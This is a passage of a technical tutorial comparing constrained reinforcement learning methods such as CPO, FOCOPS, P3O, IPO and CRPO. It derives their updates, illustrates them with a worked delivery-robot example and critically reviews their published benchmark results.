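CPO can't solve its problem exactly for a neural network, so it approximates the reward and cost surrogates by straight lines and the KL divergence by a quadratic. Write g for the gradient of the reward surrogate, b for the gradient of cost, and F for the Fisher matrix. The approximate problem is then to maximise gᵀΔθ subject to

J_C(π_k) − d + bᵀΔθ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ δ.

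Its solution has the form

Δθ = (1/τ) F⁻¹(g − λb),

where τ is the multiplier of the trust region and λ is the multiplier of the cost limit. With one cost limit, a formula gives both. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate the products with F⁻¹. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that these calculations made CPO 22 to 32 per cent slower to run, which is a real but modest price.

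The straight-line approximation can break the limit by itself. At p = 0.2, the robot's cost rises by 0.48 per unit of θ, so a line predicts that θ can rise by 0.83 before the cost reaches 2. In fact the slope steepens on the way, and this step would take p to 0.365 and the cost to 2.10. CPO therefore follows each proposed step with a line search, which shortens the step until the surrogates themselves satisfy the constraints. Shortening this one by a fifth gives a cost of 1.98. (With δ = 0.01, the trust region would have stopped the robot sooner.)

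A line search can't correct errors in the data, however. If the sampled advantages are wrong, CPO may accept a policy that breaks the limit. It can still proceed normally if some policy within the trust region meets the limit. If none does, CPO ignores the reward and takes the largest step it can in the direction that lowers cost:

Δθ = −√(2δ / bᵀF⁻¹b) · F⁻¹b.

At p = 0.9 the robot's cost is 3.7, and with δ = 0.01 it needs about nine updates to get back to the limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) is written for problems where the limit is zero. It requires every update to achieve a set share of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward, so it needs no separate recovery mode. With the share set to 1, it behaves like CPO.

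In the original experiments, simulated robots had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrow safe strip, or gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, whereas a primal-dual method with the same trust region sometimes overshot. In most of these tests, however, the measured cost included a safety margin based on the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon. Without the margin, CPO did not quite meet the limit on the true cost. The experiments also show why a fixed penalty is hard to choose. On the circle task for a four-legged "ant", a penalty of 1 led to enormous costs, while with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

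### FOCOPS: solve for the policy, then train the network

CPO needs approximations because it searches over a network's parameters. FOCOPS (first order constrained optimization in policy space; Zhang et al., 2020) first solves the same problem over all possible policies, where the solution has a simple formula. It then trains the network to match that solution.

Over all policies, the problem is convex. The expected advantages are linear in the probabilities π(a | s), and KL(π, π_k) is convex in π. If the current policy is feasible, it satisfies the cost condition, and it lies strictly inside the trust region because its divergence from itself is zero. This is enough for the duality gap to be zero. With multipliers τ for the trust region and λ for cost, the Lagrangian is

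E_s[ Σ_a π(a | s)(A_R − λA_C) − τ·KL(π, π_k) ] + τδ + λ(1 − γ)(d − J_C(π_k)).

Once τ and λ are fixed, the choice in one state doesn't affect the choice in another, so we can solve each state separately. In one state, the task is to maximise

Σ_a π(a)·[ A_R(a) − λA_C(a) − τ·log(π(a)/π_k(a)) ]

while the probabilities sum to 1. Let ζ be the multiplier for that last condition. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

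A_R(a) − λA_C(a) − τ·log(π(a)/π_k(a)) − τ + ζ = 0.

Since τ and ζ are the same for every action, they only affect the scale of the probabilities. Solving for π(a) and rescaling gives the target policy:

π*(a | s) = π_k(a | s) · exp( (A_R(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)) / τ ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all actions. An action becomes more likely if its reward advantage exceeds λ times its cost advantage. The temperature τ sets how strongly: a low τ puts nearly all the probability on the best action, and a high τ keeps the policy close to the old one. NPG-PD's update for tables of probabilities has the same form, with κ in place of 1/τ.

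The correct τ and λ are those that minimise the dual function,

τδ + λ(1 − γ)(d − J_C(π_k)) + τ·E_s[ log Z(s) ].

The robot starts at p = 0.2, and τ is set to 1.5, the value Zhang and colleagues used for most of their tasks. The odds of driving fast are 0.25 at p = 0.2 and 0.5 at p = 1/3, so the update has to double them. The two routes differ by 4 in reward advantage and 3 in cost advantage, so λ must satisfy (4 − 3λ)/1.5 = log 2, which gives λ ≈ 0.987.

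| Route | Old probability | A_R | A_C | A_R − λA_C | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 1.74 | 0.33 |
| Slow | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.21 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The factor is exp((A_R − λA_C)/τ), and Z is 0.2 × 1.74 + 0.8 × 0.87 = 1.04. This λ is lower than λ* = 4/3 because the temperature τ already limits the step. If the robot is already at p = 1/3, only λ = 4/3 keeps it there.

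### Training the network towards the target

No neural network represents π* exactly, so FOCOPS adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise the average of KL(π_θ, π*) over the states in the data. Substituting the formula for π* gives

KL(π_θ, π*) = KL(π_θ, π_k) + log Z(s) − (1/τ)·E[ r(θ)(A_R − λA_C) ],

where r(θ) is the probability ratio π_θ/π_k and the average is over the old policy's actions. The sum Z would be very hard to compute for a robot with continuous actions, but it doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient:

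∇KL(π_θ, π_k) − (1/τ)·E[ ∇r(θ)·(A_R − λA_C) ].

The algorithm can estimate this from samples, without second derivatives. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the ordinary surrogate for A_R − λA_C, minus τ times the KL divergence, so in practice FOCOPS is close to PPO-Lagrangian with a KL penalty instead of clipping.

Two safeguards keep the network near π_k. The algorithm removes a sampled state from the gradient if KL(π_θ, π_k) in that state exceeds δ, and it stops a pass over the data early if the average divergence exceeds δ. Both are necessary because a fixed τ no longer enforces the trust region. The robot's step from 0.2 to 1/3 has a divergence of 0.049, more than the δ of 0.02 that Zhang and colleagues paired with τ = 1.5. An exact solution with δ = 0.02 would have λ = 0, τ ≈ 8.7 and p = 0.28.

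### A shortcut for the multiplier

Zhang and colleagues keep τ fixed and adjust λ by gradient descent on the dual function. The derivative with respect to λ is

(1 − γ)(d − J_C(π_k)) − E[ A_C(s, a) ],

with states from π_k and actions from π*. It compares the unused budget with the predicted rise in cost, and is zero when π* is predicted to use the budget exactly. In the statement of this result, their Corollary 2, the paper shows the reward advantage A_R instead, and Zhang and colleagues have the same formula in the conference version. The proof in the appendix arrives at A_C, which is correct. A programmer who used the printed formula in full would steer the robot from 0.2 to p = 0.3 instead of 1/3.

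The misprint does not affect the FOCOPS implementation, which omits the term. Omitting it relies on the assumption that π* is close to π_k. A policy's own actions always have an average advantage of zero, for both reward and cost, so under this assumption the term is approximately zero. The remaining update is PPO-Lagrangian's, which depends only on J_C(π_k) − d, with a cap on λ.

This shortcut loses most of CPO's ability to anticipate constraint violations. Suppose the robot starts at p = 0.2 with λ = 0. The current policy is under its limit, so the shortcut leaves λ at 0, and the target policy drives fast with probability 0.78 at a cost of 3.35. The full derivative is 0.4 − 1.75 = −1.35, so descent on the dual function would have raised λ immediately. Under the shortcut, only the filter and the early stop limit how far the policy moves. With δ = 0.02, p rises to about 0.28 and then to about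 0.38, where the cost is 2.13. Only then does λ start to rise.

CPO's worst-case bound also applies to π*, but only if the multipliers are correct and π_k is feasible. It doesn't hold exactly for a network that approximates π* with a fixed τ and a delayed λ. The feasibility assumption failed at the start of two of the original tasks, where the untrained policy exceeded the cost limit. FOCOPS recovered in both because λ kept rising until the policy met the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this recovery.

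### The original FOCOPS experiments

The 2020 experiments used six simulated robots. The cost was the robot's speed, and the limit was half the speed an unconstrained PPO agent reached after a million samples. Zhang and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds. The results for three of the harder robots are below, with reward before the slash and cost after it.

| Robot (cost limit) | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
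|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103.12) | 1,291 / 98.8 | 1,586 / 107.8 | 1,406 / 100.3 | 1,830 / 102.8 |
| HalfCheetah (151.99) | 1,141 / 151.5 | 1,622 / 164.9 | 1,471 / 150.1 | 1,612 / 152.4 |
| Humanoid (20.14) | 471 / 18.9 | 4,062 / 19.2 | 3,953 / 15.8 | 4,530 / 18.6 |

FOCOPS had the highest reward on five of the six robots. On HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward but exceeded the cost limit by nearly 9 per cent. FOCOPS also exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but by less than the statistical uncertainty.

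In two circle tasks, an ant and a humanoid earned reward for running around a circle of radius 10 but incurred cost outside a strip extending 3 or 2.5 units either side of the centre. All four methods ended close to the cost limit of 50. With the ant, FOCOPS earned a reward of 966, compared with 637 for PPO-Lagrangian and 391 for CPO. With the humanoid, it earned 1,106, compared with 1,025 for PPO-Lagrangian and 671 for CPO.

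These are good results against CPO, and they show that a constrained method can do well without second derivatives. The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian is less convincing. In the main results on Humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian earned about a tenth of FOCOPS's reward. But in the paper's sensitivity tests on the same robot, it earned 73 per cent of an unconstrained agent's reward for most values of the cap, and FOCOPS earned 87 per cent. The tenfold gap is therefore probably due more to the settings than to the method. FOCOPS has also done less well in some later reruns by other groups, and *CAPSULE* (2026) describes it as simple and often data-efficient but prone to instability.

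The sensitivity tests covered ten values of the temperature τ, from 0.1 to 5. The average cost stayed between 50 and 51 per cent of the unconstrained agent's cost at every temperature, against a target of 50 per cent. The average reward was between 70 and 73 per cent of the unconstrained agent's for τ from 1 to 3, but fell to 53 per cent at τ = 0.1 and 63 per cent at τ = 5. Zhang and colleagues call FOCOPS largely insensitive to τ, which is fair for the middle of the range.

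Changing the cap on λ hardly affected the reward, and removing it made little difference. But a cap of 1 let the average cost rise to 55 per cent, and to more than 60 per cent on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. A high cap or none is therefore the better choice for a designer who doesn't know λ*.

### PCPO: improve first, project afterwards

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits CPO's update into two steps. Its method, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step that ignores the cost limit. If the resulting policy is predicted to break the limit, PCPO then moves it to the nearest policy predicted to meet the limit, measuring distance either by KL divergence or between the policies' parameters. This makes the update simpler, but the constraint has no influence until the reward step is over.

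PCPO does not need a separate recovery mode, because the projection works from any starting point. The projection also has no trust region of its own, so PCPO can bring the robot back to its limit from p = 0.9 in one update, while CPO needs about nine. But PCPO approximates the cost with a straight line, and the cost is nearly flat in θ at that point, so the projection overshoots and takes p down to 0.02. The robot becomes safe but gives up almost all of the fast route's extra reward.

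The theory reflects this difference. For a feasible policy, PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO. For a policy with violation v, the bound replaces δ by

δ + v² / (2bᵀF⁻¹b).

For the robot at p = 0.9 this is 1.79 instead of 0.01, so a large violation permits a very large step.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on circle and gathering tasks and on two traffic problems. In one of these, an agent controlled the traffic lights in a grid of streets and had to keep traffic flowing without leaving any light red for more than seven seconds. On average, PCPO had 3.5 times less constraint violation than the best earlier methods and about 15 per cent more reward. But every method used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in TRPO's walking experiments. This setting makes each of CPO's recovery steps a tenth as long but doesn't limit how far PCPO's projection can move, so it may account for some of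 PCPO's advantage. Zhang and colleagues observe that PCPO doesn't consistently beat CPO even in its own paper, and it still needs second derivatives in both steps.

### CUP: projection with gradients alone

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, kept PCPO's two steps but removed the second derivatives. Their method, CUP, uses gradient steps to maximise the reward surrogate minus a penalty on √KL. It then finds a policy close to the result by minimising

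KL(π_half, π_θ) + λ·(predicted cost + β·√KL(π_k, π_θ) − d),

where π_half is the policy after the reward step and β sets a margin for prediction error. The algorithm updates λ as PPO-Lagrangian does, but since λ appears only in the projection, it doesn't alter the reward step.

CUP also extends the theory to generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which most implementations use to estimate advantages. GAE blends short-range and long-range estimates to reduce noise. CPO's bound doesn't cover GAE and is a special case of CUP's bound. But unless the blend is purely short-range, CUP's bound grows with the number of states. It therefore guarantees nothing for a robot whose state is a list of continuous measurements, because the number of possible states is infinite.

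In tests on five simulated robot tasks with ten seeds each, CUP was the only method whose average cost met the limit on all five. It also earned more reward than FOCOPS on every task, for example 1,744 against 1,663 on Ant. PCPO's cost was far over the limit on three tasks.

The Humanoid results need more caution. CUP earned 1,067 there, FOCOPS 543 and CPO 327. In the FOCOPS paper, with almost the same cost limit, FOCOPS earned 4,530 and CPO 3,953. CUP's winning score is about a quarter of what FOCOPS and CPO earned in that paper. Differences in training length or settings may explain the gap, but the Humanoid ranking is weak evidence of how the methods compare at their best.

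### FCPO: updates that are always solvable

CPO and FOCOPS both start from an optimization problem that may have no solution when the current policy is far over its limit. Sun and colleagues presented FCPO (feasible constraint policy optimization), which avoids this problem, at the AAMAS conference in 2026. FCPO lets the update break the limit but subtracts M times the predicted violation from the reward surrogate, so every policy in the trust region is a feasible solution.

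If M is at least as large as the optimal multiplier, the penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained one. With M = 2, the robot's objective rises by 4 per unit of p below p = 1/3 and falls by 2 per unit above it, so it peaks at p = 1/3. With M = 1, which is below the optimal multiplier of 4/3, the objective keeps rising and the robot always drives fast.

The penalty has a sharp corner at the limit, which makes gradient methods unstable. FCPO avoids the corner with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard way to split a hard problem into easier ones. It introduces a slack variable ξ that should equal the unused budget, and writes v for the predicted cost minus d, so that v + ξ should be zero. It then repeats three steps:

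1. Improve the policy on the reward surrogate minus (ρ/2)(v + ξ + λ/ρ)², with ξ and λ fixed.
2. Choose the ξ that minimises M·max(0, −ξ) + (ρ/2)(v + ξ + λ/ρ)², with the policy fixed.
3. Set λ ← λ + ρ(v + ξ).

The corner appears only in the second step, which involves a single number and has an exact solution. Substituting that solution into the third step gives λ ← λ + ρv, with λ kept between 0 and M. This update resembles FOCOPS's shortcut, but it uses the new policy's predicted violation, v, instead of the old policy's measured violation. FCPO can therefore correct λ several times on the same batch of data.

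In the robot example, suppose ρ = 1 and M = 2, λ and ξ start at 0, and we ignore the trust region. The first pass gives a proposed p of 0.78 and raises λ to 4/3. The second pass changes the proposed p to 1/3, before the robot has driven anywhere.

Sun and colleagues prove that, whatever the starting policy, an idealised version of their method never increases violations from one update to the next. This version adds worst-case errors to its estimates, as CPO's stricter update does. The version they run uses a trust region and PPO's clipping, and their only guarantee for it is CPO's bound plus any violation that the update leaves in place.

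The entries below compare FCPO with four other methods on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. Each entry gives reward before the slash and cost after it.

| Task | CPO | FOCOPS | PPO with PID | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 87.0 / 15.0 | 64.2 / 84.1 | 86.6 / 46.9 | 96.2 / 13.7 |
| CarCircle | 37.3 / 64.7 | 37.9 / 92.1 | 35.6 / 35.0 | 38.7 / 16.1 |
| PointGoal | 20.0 / 26.5 | 16.7 / 29.3 | 9.4 / 28.6 | 21.3 / 29.8 |
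| CarGoal | 22.5 / 30.3 | 19.8 / 30.8 | 12.2 / 24.6 | 24.0 / 31.4 |
| Ant | 3,031 / 14.3 | 3,035 / 13.9 | 3,271 / 30.0 | 3,336 / 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,844 / 21.0 | 2,875 / 0.5 | 3,002 / 2.2 | 3,053 / 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 39.5 / 26.7 | 44.6 / 25.2 | 41.3 / 23.2 | 147.4 / 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 6,388 / 0.2 | 5,934 / 20.4 | 6,408 / 36.5 | 6,620 / 5.9 |

FCPO earned the most reward on all eight tasks and met the cost limit on six. On the two Goal tasks it also had the highest cost of any method, so its extra reward there may come from taking more risk. Its lead is small on most of the running tasks, but on Swimmer it earned more than three times as much reward as any competitor.

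The table is based on one training run per method, which Sun and colleagues tested on ten new random seeds, so it gives little evidence of how much the results would vary between training runs. For CarCircle, the paper gives CPO the same figures as a penalty method called P3O, so at least one of the two entries is probably a copying error. Sun and colleagues also switched off the policies' randomness during testing. This roughly doubled the reward on PointCircle compared with training, but the tested policies were not the ones whose cost the algorithm had controlled.

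Varying M across 5, 10, 20 and 40 changed the reward on most tasks by only a few per cent, as the theory predicts once M exceeds the optimal multiplier. On PointGoal, the cost stayed above 25 at every setting, so raising M did not fix the violations there.

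## Penalties, barriers and switching rules

Instead of learning a multiplier, some methods add a fixed penalty or barrier to the objective, and others switch between raising the reward and lowering the cost. At the delivery robot's best feasible policy, p = 1/3, one unit of cost is worth λ* = 4/3 units of reward, so each of these methods has to produce that trade-off in some other way.

### P3O and the exact penalty

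Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep PPO's objective and subtract a penalty for any cost above the limit. Their method, P3O, aims to maximise

J_R − κ·max(0, J_C − d),

where κ is a constant. The penalty has the same shape as FCPO's, so κ = 2 leads the robot to p = 1/3 and κ = 1 makes it always drive fast. At the limit the penalty has a corner, where its slope jumps from 0 to κ. A policy can settle there if λ* lies between those two values.

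Zhang and colleagues give the same condition as for FCPO, that κ must be at least as large as the largest multiplier. Their proof compares the penalty with the Lagrangian. If v is a policy's violation, then

J_R − κ·max(0, v) ≤ J_R − λ*·max(0, v) ≤ J_R − λ*v,

and the last expression never exceeds the best feasible return if the duality gap is zero. But κ has to be strictly larger than λ*. At κ = 4/3 exactly, every p from 1/3 to 1 gives the robot a score of 7.33, including the policy that always drives fast.

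In practice, P3O estimates both returns with PPO's clipped surrogates. Suppose the robot starts at p = 0.5, with κ = 2 and a clipping range of 0.2. The penalty outweighs the reward, so p falls until it reaches 0.4, where clipping removes the cost gradient and the first update stops. A second update, on a new batch of data, lowers p to 1/3, where the penalty switches off.

The surrogates are inexact because they use states from the old policy, so a very large κ is not as safe as it would be with exact surrogates. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to κ·m·√δ, where m is the number of limits and δ is the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. A designer therefore needs a κ above the unknown λ*, but not far above it. P3O can start with a small κ and multiply it by a constant after each gradient step, up to a cap.

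It can also rescale the reward and cost advantages so that each has a standard deviation of 1. On the robot, the smallest adequate κ then becomes 1, whatever the units of reward and cost. The violation needs the same rescaling, or the limit would move. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) gives the corrected term for a walking robot with several limits, each with its own κ:

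clipped cost surrogate + ((1 − γ)(J_C − d) + m_C) / s_C,

where m_C and s_C are the mean and standard deviation of the original cost advantages.

In the P3O paper's tests, with five runs per method, a four-legged robot was rewarded for moving in a circle under a cost limit of 50. P3O reached a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, while FOCOPS reached 232 at a cost of 35. P3O's lead may therefore come partly from running closer to the limit. In a gathering task with a limit of 0.5, P3O reached a reward of 4.57 at a cost of 0.51, and the next best method, PPO-Lagrangian, reached 3.49 at a cost of 0.48.

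Another test had separate limits for hazards and pillars. The untrained agent broke the hazard limit but rarely reached a pillar, and the risk of hitting pillars grew as it learned to move faster. P3O failed to control one cost when it penalized only the other. With both penalties, it met both limits but earned a lower reward.

### Why a quadratic penalty leaves a violation

A smooth penalty has no corner. If the objective is

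J_R − (β/2)·max(0, J_C − d)²,

the price of cost is β times the violation. This price equals λ* only if the violation is λ*/β, so the best policy always breaks a limit that matters. The robot's violation is 0.67 for β = 2 and 0.067 for β = 20. APPO removes this leftover violation by adding a multiplier to the quadratic term.

### IPO's barrier inside the limit

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, make cost expensive before the policy reaches the limit. Interior-point policy optimization adds a logarithm to PPO's objective:

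J_R + log(d − J_C)/t.

As the slack d − J_C shrinks to zero, the logarithm falls to minus infinity. The marginal penalty on cost is 1/(t × slack), so a larger t weakens the barrier except very close to the limit.

With t = 10, the marginal penalty reaches 4/3 when the slack is 0.075. The robot then takes the fast route with probability 0.308 and earns 7.23, 0.1 less than the best feasible return.

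That shortfall is exactly 1/t, and Liu and colleagues prove that with m limits it is at most m/t. They use 1/(t × slack) as the Lagrange multiplier for each limit. Each multiplier times its slack is 1/t, so the dual function is m/t above the policy's return, and no feasible policy can have a return above the dual function. The proof assumes that the policy maximises the Lagrangian at these multipliers. Gradient training of a neural network can't ensure this, because a zero gradient doesn't imply a maximum.

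IPO also needs a feasible policy to start from. For the coin-tossing robot, d − J_C is −0.5, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Zhang and colleagues make this objection and add that training from an infeasible policy needs a separate recovery phase.

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO on three simulated tasks, with ten runs each. IPO reached a higher reward at a lower cost, though CPO converged faster. They also compared IPO with a primal-dual method, but they attribute that method's poor result on one task to a bad initial multiplier and learning rate, so this comparison is weaker evidence. Raising t increased both reward and cost and slowed convergence, so a designer can find a suitable t by binary search.

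In one test with a loose limit, an agent collected apples among bombs and was allowed to hit an average of one bomb per episode. An untrained policy hit about 0.8. With training, CPO's average rose to about 1, while IPO's fell to about 0.25, and each earned almost as much reward as its unconstrained counterpart. IPO's barrier penalizes cost even when the policy is well within the limit. In this task the penalty barely reduced reward, but where cost and reward conflict, it makes the policy more cautious than the limit requires.

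### A barrier that continues past the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, repair the barrier so that it works from an infeasible start. (They abbreviate their method to PCPO, like the older projection method.) With v = J_C − d, their penalty is

−log(−v)/t if v ≤ −1/t², and

t·v + (1 + 2 log t)/t otherwise.

The second line continues the first with a constant slope of t, so the penalty for each extra unit of cost never exceeds t. For t = 10, the straight part starts at a slack of 0.01. The robot's best policy is still p = 0.308, but a robot that tosses a coin now incurs a penalty of 10 per extra unit of cost and moves back towards the limit.

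This modification brings back P3O's condition on the coefficient. With t = 1, the penalty per unit of cost never exceeds 1, which is below λ* = 4/3, so the robot always drives fast.

The method also adds a bonus for exploring near the limit. The bonus grows with |A_C| divided by the slack, and Yang and colleagues say it encourages behaviour likely to stay feasible. The absolute value makes this doubtful, because the printed formula can give a larger bonus to the more dangerous route. It does so at p = 0.308, where the cost advantage is 2.08 for the fast route and −0.93 for the slow route. The bonus also adds to the theoretical gap of m/t.

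According to one of their propositions, the method's total violation is lower than that of Lagrangian methods by a margin that grows without bound, from any starting policy. This can't hold as stated, because if the robot's limit were 5, both routes would always satisfy it and neither method could have any violation.

The experiments are more favourable. They include IPO and exterior penalty policy optimization (EPO, by Gao and colleagues), which adapts its penalty during training. The results below are averages over six runs, with reward before the slash and cost after it.

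| Robot (cost limit) | IPO | EPO | Proactive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,096 / 247 | 1,119 / 218 | 1,342 / 239 |
| Walker (333) | 3,138 / 344 | 2,672 / 318 | 3,572 / 313 |
| Ant (465) | 3,966 / 505 | 2,975 / 442 | 3,752 / 449 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,835 / 476 | 2,680 / 429 | 3,747 / 432 |

The proactive method met all four limits and earned more reward than EPO every time. IPO exceeded three of the limits by 3 to 9 per cent, although its objective rules out any violation. However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the new barrier, because the proactive method takes TRPO-style steps that use the Fisher matrix, whereas IPO builds on PPO. The proactive method is therefore not a first-order method.

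### Barriers in the trust region: C-TRPO and C3PO

Adding a barrier to the objective changes which policy is best. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) avoids this by moving the barrier into the trust region. Its method, C-TRPO, maximises the ordinary reward surrogate but redefines the distance between policies so that every trust region contains only safe policies.

A simple distance of this kind adds to the KL divergence the term

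x − 1 − log x, where x = new slack / old slack.

The term is zero if the slack stays the same and grows without bound as the new slack approaches zero. Suppose the robot starts at p = 0.2, where its slack is 0.4, and the term may not exceed 0.1. Each update can then use up at most 38 per cent of the remaining slack. If every update uses the maximum, the probability p rises to 0.25, then 0.28, then 0.30, and approaches 1/3 without passing it.

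Because the objective contains only reward, the robot's final policy doesn't fall short of the best safe policy by 1/t. *Embedding Safety into RL* proves that a natural-gradient version of the method converges to the best safe policy. It also reports smaller constraint violations than common alternatives, with competitive returns and no more computation than CPO. The trust regions are guaranteed to be safe only for an idealised update, because the practical algorithm has to estimate the cost from samples.

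C-TRPO is a second-order method like TRPO. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) presents C3PO, a first-order approximation of C-TRPO. The barrier term depends on the new policy only through its cost, so capping this term also caps how far the cost may rise in one update. C3PO adds a P3O-style penalty to PPO's loss for any rise beyond that cap. If the old policy is already over the limit, the barrier is undefined, and C3PO's objective matches P3O's.

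The central path in C3PO's name is the curve of solutions that a barrier method follows as t grows. For the robot, p is 0.083 at t = 1, 0.308 at t = 10 and 0.331 at t = 100. Staying near this path keeps the policy away from the limit early in training. Users of C3PO must still choose a penalty coefficient, and *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* reports high final performance on several tasks when the coefficient follows a linear schedule.

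### CRPO: one goal at a time

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, use no penalty at all. Constraint-rectified policy optimization repeats the following steps for T rounds:

1. Estimate the action values for reward and for each cost under the current policy, and use them to estimate J_C.
2. If every cost is at most its limit plus a small tolerance, save the policy in a list and take one step that raises the reward.
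3. Otherwise, pick any cost that is too high and take one step that lowers it.

At the end, the algorithm returns a policy picked at random from the list. The steps can use PPO, TRPO or any other policy-gradient method.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% chance of driving fast, the tolerance is 0.1, and each step is a natural gradient step. A reward step multiplies the odds of driving fast by e^0.4, and a cost step multiplies them by e^−0.3. The policy soon repeats a cycle of seven updates, three of them reward steps and four cost steps, in which its cost ranges from 1.93 to 2.35. The ratio of cost steps to reward steps, 4/3, equals λ*, although the algorithm never calculates a multiplier.

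In each cycle, only the three policies with a cost of at most 2.1 enter the list (1.93, 2.00 and 2.06). A policy picked at random from the list earns an average reward of 7.33. During training, the policy hovers around the limit plus the tolerance, so with a tolerance of 0.5, the value used in CRPO's experiments, the robot's policy would be close to a 50-50 choice.

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies stored as tables. With high probability, both the expected shortfall in reward and the expected violation of the returned policy are at most of order

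√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 · √T),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The violation can't be large, because every policy on the list had an estimated cost within the tolerance. For the reward, the proof shows that either the list is long enough for the reward steps to have converged, or the average policy on it is already at least as good as the best feasible one.

This was the first such guarantee for a method without multipliers. However, with ten states, ten actions, γ = 0.99 and a constant factor of 1, the bound falls to 1 only after 100 million rounds.

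A second theorem covers two-layer neural networks. Its bound on violations also shrinks as 1/√T, while the earlier bound for NPG-PD shrinks as 1/T^(1/4). Reducing the violation tenfold thus takes 100 times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many for NPG-PD. The bound for neural networks has an extra error that depends on the network's width, and halving this error takes a network 256 times as wide.

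Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, each with two cost limits. CRPO kept the costs almost exactly at their limits and met those limits sooner than a primal-dual method whose multiplier started at zero. They attribute this to CRPO's immediate switch, since a multiplier takes time to fall after the cost is back within its limit. They did not compare CRPO with PID control, which also addresses that delay.

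### PCRPO: when the gradients conflict

A cost step in CRPO may undo the previous reward step. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) presents PCRPO, a method that uses a band around the cost limit. When the cost is above the band, PCRPO only lowers the cost, and when it is below the band, PCRPO only raises the reward. Inside the band, it combines the two update directions to try to make progress on both goals at once.

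Let g_r be the direction that raises reward and g_c the direction that lowers cost. If the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, PCRPO averages them. If the angle is larger, each direction works against the other, and PCRPO first removes the opposing parts:

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r·g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c,

g_c⁺ = g_c − (g_c·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

It then follows the average of g_r⁺ and g_c⁺. To first order, a step along g_c⁺ doesn't reduce the reward, because g_c⁺ is at right angles to g_r. Likewise, a step along g_r⁺ doesn't raise the cost. Suppose g_r has length 1, g_c has length 3 and the angle between them is 120 degrees. A small step along the plain average of g_r and g_c would reduce the reward by 0.25 times the step size. With the projections, the reward rises by 0.375 times the step size, and the cost still falls almost as fast.

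The method fails when the two directions are exactly opposite, because both projections are then zero. The robot has only one parameter, so its directions are always opposite. With a band from 1.8 to 2.2, a robot that starts by tossing a coin stops at p = 0.4, where it breaks the limit. A robot that starts with the slow route stops at p = 0.27, where it earns only 7.07. If the band gradually shrinks to zero, both robots reach p = 1/3.

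The difficulty remains with more parameters. If the limit binds, the reward gradient at the best feasible policy equals λ* times the cost gradient, so g_r and g_c still point in opposite directions there. Gu and colleagues prove steady improvement and claim convergence to the optimum only when the angle between g_r and g_c is below 180 degrees, which excludes this solution, where the angle is exactly 180 degrees. Hao and colleagues object that the theorem's guarantee covers only the sum of the two objectives. They propose weights that depend on the gradients' lengths, and prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, each update made when the gradients conflict improves both return and risk.

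PCRPO did better than CRPO on both reward and cost in two simulated tasks, a walking robot and a humanoid that has to stand up. But the agents ignored the cost for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration, so these tests provide little evidence about safety early in training. The results from testing the band match the robot example. With a fixed band of 20 either side of the limit, the cost settled at the edge of the band, and with a shrinking band it settled at the limit.

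### Fixed coefficients and noisy costs

Belouadah and colleagues object that penalty methods need careful tuning to avoid overcautious policies or persistent violations. P3O's results were stable over a wide range of κ in tests, which partly answers this objection. But setting κ too low is a more serious mistake than setting it too high. If the environment changes and λ* rises above κ, the robot always drives fast, just as it can with a fixed λ. More training won't correct a fixed κ, whereas a learned multiplier would rise until the violation stopped.

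Noise in the cost estimate creates a second problem, because these methods react to whether the estimate is over the limit. Suppose near-collisions on each route follow a Poisson distribution and the robot estimates its cost from 100 days of driving. Near the limit, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2. IPO's best policy at t = 10 is only 0.075 below the limit, so in about a third of batches the estimated cost would be over the limit and the logarithm would be undefined.

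With the same noise, P3O's penalty is no longer exact. The penalty is active only in batches whose estimated cost is over the limit, so its average weight is κ times the share of such batches. This average equals λ* when the share is λ*/κ. For κ = 2 the share is two thirds, which happens at a true cost of about 2.09. For κ = 20 it is one in fifteen, and the cost settles at about 1.70, where the robot's reward is 6.93. CRPO is less sensitive because it needs cost steps in four rounds out of seven, and its cost settles about 0.04 above the limit plus the tolerance.

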